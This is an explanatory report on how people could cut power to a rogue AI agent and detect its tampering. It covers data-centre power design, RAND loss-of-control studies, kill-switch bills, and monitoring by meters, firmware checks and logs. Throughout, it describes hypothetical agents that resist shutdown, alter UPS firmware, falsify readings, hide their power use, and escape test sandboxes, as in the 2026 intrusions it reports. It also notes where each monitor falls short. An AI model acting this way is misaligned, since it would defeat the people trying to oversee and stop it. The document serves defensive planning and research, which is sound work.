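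Firefighters could not use large amounts of water while the electricity was on. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*, citing the fire service's account, reports that they had met electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the room where the fire began. By 02:30, the whole building was in flames and the fire was spreading to neighbouring buildings.

BEA-RI found several reasons for the delay. The site had no easily accessible switch that would cut everything, and its own substations stood close to the fire. The utility would not work on one of them because it belonged to the customer. Its crew could not get permission to cut the power at the site because of the danger, so the utility had to cut it remotely from further up the network. The generators would have started automatically when the grid supply failed, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them first. The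 batteries were the last supply to go off. Nobody had precise information about how long they would last, and BEA-RI's estimate is about 20 minutes after the other supplies were off.

BEA-RI concludes that a data centre is self-sufficient in energy. Making one safe means stopping the grid supply, disabling the generators and discharging the batteries. BEA-RI recommended that OVHcloud write and practise emergency procedures for doing this at Strasbourg, and audit all its sites for vulnerability to fire. More generally, it wants data centres to be able to isolate themselves from the grid without waiting for an outside operator, and fire services to take part in the drills.

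The building's design and the lack of a rehearsed procedure were enough to cause the delay. No AI system was involved, and nobody was obstructing the firefighters. An agent at such a site would therefore gain time without tampering with any firmware.

However, the delay probably overstates how long it would take to stop an AI system. The fire kept people away from equipment they could normally have reached. Firefighters also needed every cable and battery near them to be safe, whereas people stopping an agent only need its servers to lose power and could leave the batteries charged behind an open breaker. But they would have to know which breaker to open, and Strasbourg had only two technicians and a guard on site that night.

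### Plans for a rogue AI

Governments would face a harder problem if they did not know which building to switch off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this that the American research organisation RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former US government officials, played the president's senior security advisers.

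In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents were responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

Players spent much of the discussion on who had attacked. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, but they wanted China's help against a rogue AI, and they could not prepare for both. They found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

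In all four runs, the players questioned whether the United States could shut down such systems on a large scale. They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous ones, but they did not know which those were or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. They also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into equipment, since a compromised system might not respond to a software command. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

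The organisers wrote the AI agents' takeover of power and water systems into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that agents could do this. It is more informative about the people who would have to respond. If experienced officials do not know what to unplug or whom to call, their uncertainty could give an agent days, far more time than a UPS battery could.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They report that AI companies' safety plans contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend regular drills and fast, flexible containment measures, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. A data-centre manager without such a threshold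 may hesitate to cut off thousands of customers on a suspicion.

RAND has also considered what could be done about an AI system that had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable:

- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.
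- **Shutting down the internet** would hinder the AI system's spread, but also essential services. The network has so many redundant routes that the shutdown would probably be incomplete.
- **Releasing other AI programs** to hunt the rogue system, or to compete with it for computing power, would be more precise. Such programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

The first option could leave a data centre running. Vermeer notes that ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably and that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, but that the pulse might do more damage to power lines. A data centre that lost grid power would switch to its generators, if they still worked, so homes and water pumps without backup would lose power first.

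Vermeer left out cutting the power to individual data centres because he was looking for measures with global reach. He expects local measures to be an important part of any overall strategy. His findings are therefore not evidence against switching off a single site.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts local and global measures into three classes of response. Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters, whole cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control permanently.

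The framework also distinguishes accidents from active resistance. If AI systems interact and cause harm that none of them intended, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers", most of which are software or legal controls rather than electrical switches. They resemble the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, and people can reset them quickly. If an AI system is actively resisting, the framework recommends escalating step by step and keeping each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

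One of Gruetzemacher's design rules is that a circuit breaker should disconnect the AI system by default if the breaker itself is compromised. This conflicts with normal data centre design, which keeps the servers on when something fails. A site could add a switch that cuts the power whenever it stops receiving a signal to stay closed, but then a fault in that signal would cut off every customer in the building. Operators would probably accept that risk only for a hall reserved for the most dangerous systems.

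Gruetzemacher also recommends physical controls that only humans could operate to shut down energy infrastructure rapidly. Like a manual disconnect, these controls would still work if an agent had altered the firmware.

### Legal powers to order a shutdown

Staff can switch off their own data centre without a special law. A government needs legal authority to force a shutdown if the owner refuses or hesitates, and lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed several versions of that authority.

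The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

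The bill explicitly lists shutdown resistance among the incidents that would justify an order, including sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and any attempt by an AI system to hide its actions from a shutdown mechanism. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic began in tests. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stops applying once an agent breaks out of its sandbox, because the bill describes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

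After an order, the government would have to verify that the company had complied, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would also have to preserve the model's file for investigators, and someone would have to guard it because it would still be a working copy.

The bill targets AI companies, so it would probably not cover a firm that only owned the building. If a company's software controls failed, the order would still oblige it to act, but it might have to persuade a landlord to open the breakers. In August, Rep. Lieu's office complained in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that none of the AI security bills in Congress had yet led to real accountability.

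In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. The campaign group Control AI backed it, according to Computer Weekly. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment with similar aims in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Another proposal, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), would have let ministers order organisations to remove, disable or modify hardware for national security reasons. Peers were still tabling amendments to the bill in late August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

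A legal power to close a data centre would be useful only if the order reached someone who could carry it out. If ministers told only the utility to cut the supply, the site would switch to its generators, as the data centres in Virginia did. The order would have to go to the people in the building, and they would need a procedure like the one BEA-RI recommended after the Strasbourg fire.

### One known site or many copies

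At a single known site, people have most of the advantages. They can disable the generators, then open the breakers and lock them. Bad design might delay them for an hour or two, but they do not need the agent's cooperation, and they can see whether the servers are off.

If the agent has copies elsewhere, some may be in countries where the order has no force. Axios wrote that there is "no single plug to pull". Suppose there are copies at 20 sites and authorities have a 95% chance of shutting down each in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Independence is a simplification because news of the first shutdown could warn the remaining copies, and a well-rehearsed order could reach every site at once. The calculation also assumes that the authorities know about all 20 sites.

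Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that spreads beyond one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three, so the response might have to jump from a single building to whole cloud regions. Those measures work only if the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and it may instead have spread to consumer devices.

Controlling the chips themselves would avoid some of these difficulties. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Withholding the licence would stop the chips wherever they were, even if the building still had battery or generator power. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the technology into all cutting-edge AI chips, and it would not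 help with chips already in use without it.

Even a complete power cut only contains an agent. Gruetzemacher treats removing it as a separate task, because restoring power too early could let the agent start running again. Servers may restart their programs automatically when the electricity returns, and an agent could have left dormant copies on other machines. Staff would therefore need to keep the breakers open until they had searched or replaced the storage. Gruetzemacher suggests data centres then restart in a restricted "safe mode", so people can check the systems before returning them to normal use.

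## Which monitoring would reveal tampering with power equipment

People who cut the power to stop an AI agent need to know that its servers are really off. Ideally, they would also learn of any tampering before they had to open a breaker. Power-management software alone cannot confirm that the servers are off or that nothing has been tampered with, because an agent that had broken into it might control what it displays. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from something the agent cannot alter, such as a separate electricity meter or a person in the room.

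### Meters outside the managed network

A meter measures the power flowing through one feeder or cable. It is independent if staff get its readings without relying on the power-management network, for instance by reading its display. A disagreement between the meter and the software is a sign of possible tampering. Normally their readings rise and fall together, with a fairly steady gap due to power lost in transformers and UPS units.

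Most disagreements would have ordinary causes, such as a badly calibrated sensor or a wiring diagram that assigns a row of racks to the wrong feeder. A meter also cannot distinguish one use of electricity from another, and its position determines which power sources it can measure. A meter on the utility's side of the site reads zero after the site is disconnected from the grid, even if generators are keeping every server on. A meter between the UPS and the racks measures power from the grid, a generator or the UPS batteries. It would miss only servers running on batteries in their own racks.

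### A hall that is off on the screen but not on the meter

Suppose staff shut down a 30-megawatt hall. The management software shows it as off, but an independent meter on the hall's feeder still reads 4 megawatts.

Unless the meter is faulty, something on that feeder is using power, though it may not be the servers. Pumps and fans may keep running after the servers stop, or the UPS may be recharging its batteries. If the batteries store 2.5 megawatt-hours, as in the earlier example, charging them at 4 megawatts takes about 40 minutes at most, so recharging can't explain a reading that stays at 4 megawatts for two hours.

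The servers might also be on but idle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that idle NVIDIA A100 chips drew between 63 and 96 watts each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 modern AI chips, so this hall might hold 30,000. If those chips idled at similar power, they would draw 2 to 3 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers.

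A second measurement, on the output cables of each UPS, would show whether the servers have power. An electrician can take it with a clamp meter, a hand-held device that senses the current in a cable from outside. If the cables carry almost no current, the 4 megawatts are going to cooling or other equipment. If they carry most of that power, the servers are on and the shutdown has failed, even if the screen shows otherwise. Staff can then open the breakers on those cables and check that the feeder reading falls.

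A frozen display or a mislabelled breaker produces the same mismatch between screen and equipment as tampering does, so finding the cause would still require examining the equipment and its records.

### Checking that firmware is genuine and unchanged

A firmware check compares the code in a device with a copy known to be good. It usually relies on a hash, a short string calculated from the code that changes if even one character of the code does. Manufacturers can also sign firmware with a secret key, so that devices can reject code from anyone else. The hash normally stays the same for months or years and changes only with a planned update. The most likely false alarm is an update that a technician installed but did not record.

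*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes mechanisms for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that occur anyway, and recovering quickly and securely. Firmware protection was inadequate in the UPS devices that Armis examined and was switched off on some of the controllers in Poland. The damaged Polish controllers might have restored themselves if they had held a protected copy of their original firmware.

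The guidance is voluntary and mainly for manufacturers and component suppliers, though buyers can use it when choosing equipment. NIST describes its subject as the hardware and firmware of a computer system. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* gives two examples from servers: the firmware that starts the computer, and the firmware that runs the baseboard management controller, a small chip that lets staff switch a server on and off remotely. An agent trying to stay on might find that controller more useful than a UPS. Manufacturers of UPS units and inverters can follow the same principles.

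A matching hash shows only that the code came from the manufacturer. Old firmware with a known flaw would pass the check, and so would a device with genuine firmware but dangerous settings, such as the UPS units that attackers scheduled to shut down during the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine. Altered firmware might also return a false hash, so the check should run on a protected part of the device or on separate equipment.

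### Watching traffic on equipment networks

Traffic between power devices is usually more regular than office traffic. The same controllers exchange the same kinds of message all day, so staff can record a baseline of which devices communicate and how. A device that suddenly scans its neighbours or uploads firmware to them would stand out. A contractor's laptop would too, and maintenance is probably the main source of false alarms. Staff can also make the opposite mistake, as they did at the smaller Polish plant when they took a real attack for a contractor's error.

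In North America, a new standard drafted by NERC will require grid companies to look for unusual activity inside the most important grid-control networks, keep the data about it, and protect that data from unauthorised deletion or change. *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explains that earlier rules guarded the edge of the network, so a supplier or employee with authorised access could still introduce a threat. An AI agent with a legitimate login would be in the same position.

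FERC approved a broader version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. It adds systems that control access to the protected network or to the rooms that house it. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, the requirements take effect in stages:

| From 1 October | What grid companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Networks inside the protected perimeter at main and backup control centres |
| 2029 | Systems that control access to those networks and buildings |
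| 2030 | Remaining medium-impact systems with outside connections, for example at substations and power stations |
| 2031 | Access-control systems associated with those remaining systems |

Neither version is enforceable yet. Even in 2031, the rule will not cover systems that NERC ranks as having a low impact on the grid, or medium-impact systems without outside connections. NERC's *CIP-015-1* exempts companies that have only these systems.

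The rule also does not cover a data centre's own power equipment. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal for separate data-centre standards to FERC in November. The proposed standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). A site with only the 30-megawatt hall would fall below the 50-megawatt threshold.

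The first of these standards will probably not require monitoring inside the building. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order behind them, concerns the risks that large computing loads pose to the grid. But the order requires NERC to develop rules for registering the companies responsible for such loads, which could make it easier to apply later standards to those companies. NERC must submit a plan for its next steps by 1 March 2027.

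Voluntary monitoring is patchy. Dragos found that only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring, although it sells such monitoring and its customers may not be typical. Dragos also describes a hacking group that surveyed American operator screens, meters and remote gateways between March and July 2025, so networked meters need protection too.

Traffic monitoring misses commands entered on a device's front panel and anything sent over a connection staff do not know about. It can show that a command came from a technician's account, but not whether the technician sent it.

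### Logs that an intruder cannot erase

Device logs list who logged in and which settings they changed. At a well-run site, each change matches a work order, so a change without one is a sign of possible tampering. Many of the false alarms would come from staff who make urgent repairs and do the paperwork later.

In Poland, the attackers erased some logs and the factory resets erased others. A site can guard against both by immediately copying each log entry to a separate system that nobody on the equipment network can edit. FERC asked NERC for measures that "minimize the likelihood of an attacker removing evidence", and the same approach would suit a data centre. An unexpected gap in the copied log would itself be a warning.

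A separate copy of a device's log contains only what the device recorded. Many devices record a change of setting but not the reading that prompted it, so investigators may know that someone raised a voltage limit but not whether there was a good reason.

### Inspection by people on site

Someone standing in the hall can see the position of a breaker, hear whether the fans are running, feel whether the air behind a rack is warm, and check equipment cabinets for broken seals. Normally, these observations match the wiring diagram and the screen. Small lights that stay on after a server has stopped, or fans that keep turning for a while, could cause a false alarm. An inspector can't see a firmware change by looking at the device, and checking all 480 distribution units in the design by Challa and colleagues would take a long time.

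Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors. They describe a system in which chips stay off if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, with continuous checks that they remain off. As a last resort, they expect an operator to be able to cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. The Strasbourg site had no such point, so this would work only where the builders had provided one and staff had practised using it.

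### Using power to measure AI computing

If governments agreed to limit AI computing, power readings might also help them check how much takes place at a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the operator declare its work, that inspectors rerun parts of it, and that sensors check whether the chips used more power than the declared work needed. The method is meant to catch a dishonest operator, but it could also reveal an agent running undeclared work without the operator's knowledge.

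Its main weakness is accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple equation:

Total energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

A meter measures only the total energy used. On the A100 chips tested, one operation in a common number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. Ignoring overhead, 219 joules could therefore have powered between 100 trillion and 199 trillion operations.

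In the worst calculated case, a meter and a check on the declared number format cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip handles some other formats faster. This is a cautious upper limit, and hidden work reached 41% in the accompanying tests. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under matching conditions, the limit would fall to about 34%, or to 5.9% with further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead. But rerunning the work helps much less unless inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that is ready for use.

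Verifying a shutdown is much easier than estimating how much computation is running. Nearly all the uncertainty in that estimate comes from permitted work and the power that idle chips use, and a hall that is meant to be off should have neither. Staff can see from the power draw that something is still running, without converting megawatts into operations.

Inspectors could look for patterns in a site's power use instead of adding up its energy. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls with the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site whose meter took at least two readings a second. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of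 five-minute periods without such a run, which would be about three a day at one site. Combining results over longer periods greatly reduced the false alarms, and a day of observation still caught 87% of runs under the most effective disguise they tried.

Other programs with a regular cycle, including large batches of ordinary AI requests, could trigger this method. Batteries that smooth a site's demand for the grid could also flatten the rhythm, so Kimpson and colleagues recommend a second meter between the batteries and the chips at such sites. The results come from simulated data, and the simulation of ordinary AI use has weaker support than the simulation of training.

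Sensors closer to the chips have done well in real tests, but only on single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They used an external probe because the operator controls the software that reads the chip's own sensors.

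*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested a different approach, in which inspectors record the power pattern of approved work and watch for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among approved work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But when the recordings of approved work left out idle periods, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson also suggests occasionally running some known training to confirm that the monitor still detects it.

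One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip. But if a site monitored 10,000 chips individually at the same error rate, staff would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

These pattern-based methods are also better suited to finding hidden training than to finding a misaligned agent. An agent that is planning or using tools runs a model in the ordinary way, so its power pattern would probably resemble that of any other customer's agent. Inspectors could notice the agent if the site was doing more work than it had declared, but not if the agent's work replaced someone else's.

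The other main objection is secrecy. A sensor inside a rival's data centre could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Even a sensor without hidden functions might reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the structure and even the contents of AI models from physical signals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends simple, open designs that both sides can inspect, dismantling a random sample of devices, and strict limits on what the devices can transmit. Good accuracy might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. A company checking its own shutdown can avoid most of the secrecy problem because the readings never have to leave the company.

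Sensors can't help at sites that inspectors haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the research group Epoch AI has identified facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it searched only for large facilities.

### Which monitoring suits which threat

The value of each kind of monitoring depends on what the agent is trying to do with the power equipment.

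| Monitoring | Keeping its own power on | Threatening other people's electricity | Hiding its power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent meters | Show whether the servers still have power | Show disruption only after it starts | Reveal megawatts, but may miss a few racks |
| Firmware checks | Find altered UPS or server firmware, but not changed settings | Help if manufacturers and owners check their inverters | Find altered firmware in sensors |
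| Traffic monitoring | May reveal preparation | Best chance of early warning, on the networks under threat | May reveal someone reaching the sensors |
| Separate logs | Show changed settings and new accounts | Show the same at the companies under threat | Show changes to how sensors report |
| People on site | Can see that servers are on and open the breakers | Cannot cover thousands of homes | Can find running servers if they know where to look |

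If an agent threatens a blackout, the monitoring that would give early warning mostly belongs to companies other than the data-centre operator. The operator could monitor its own UPS units perfectly and never notice that an agent had entered an inverter manufacturer's cloud service. The North American rule would not normally cover this either, because it applies to companies that run the grid, not to those that make equipment for homes.

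Detecting an agent that hides its power use depends as much on the number of meters as on their independence. A meter accurate to within 1% could be off by 300 kilowatts on a 30-megawatt feeder, enough to miss several racks. On a row of racks that draws 1 megawatt, it could be off by only 10 kilowatts. Separate meters on each row would therefore catch much smaller discrepancies, although staff would have more readings to compare and more meters to calibrate.

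### Finding out whether an AI was responsible

Altered firmware in a UPS is evidence of tampering, but whoever finds it may not know whether a criminal, a careless technician, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent changed it. In the intrusions of 2026, alerts about network scans, unusual accounts and outgoing data revealed a problem, but Hugging Face did not know at first that AI agents were responsible.

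The best evidence that an AI agent tampered with power equipment would come from matching the agent's record of its actions against the separate equipment log. If the agent's record shows that it connected to a UPS at 14:03, and the equipment log shows a change at the same moment, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely. Speed is weak evidence of an AI, because human attackers also use automated programs, and an agent using a stolen login looks like the login's owner. The data-centre operator usually holds the equipment log, while the AI developer or its customer holds the agent's record, so these companies would need to agree in advance on how to compare the two quickly.

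Oversight of the agent could also give a warning before it reaches any equipment. Developers can limit its permissions, record its actions in a log it cannot edit, and have people or other AI systems review its actions and written reasoning. Monitoring the power equipment adds a check that does not depend on the agent's honesty or on the developer noticing a problem.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests a way to judge how serious such evidence is. It lists seven indicators, including self-preserving behaviour, deception and acquiring resources without permission. Its warning levels rise from 1, for behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, to 5, for a system that people can no longer correct. Three or more indicators in a single case point to level 4. An agent that used a stolen login to alter a UPS and then falsified the readings would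 probably meet that standard. The intrusions of July 2026 are harder to classify, because they began in tests but reached real organisations.

The indicators describe how AI systems behave, so they are of little use until someone has linked the tampering to an AI system. Staff can open a breaker before then, but they need to know whether an AI system was involved before they close it again.
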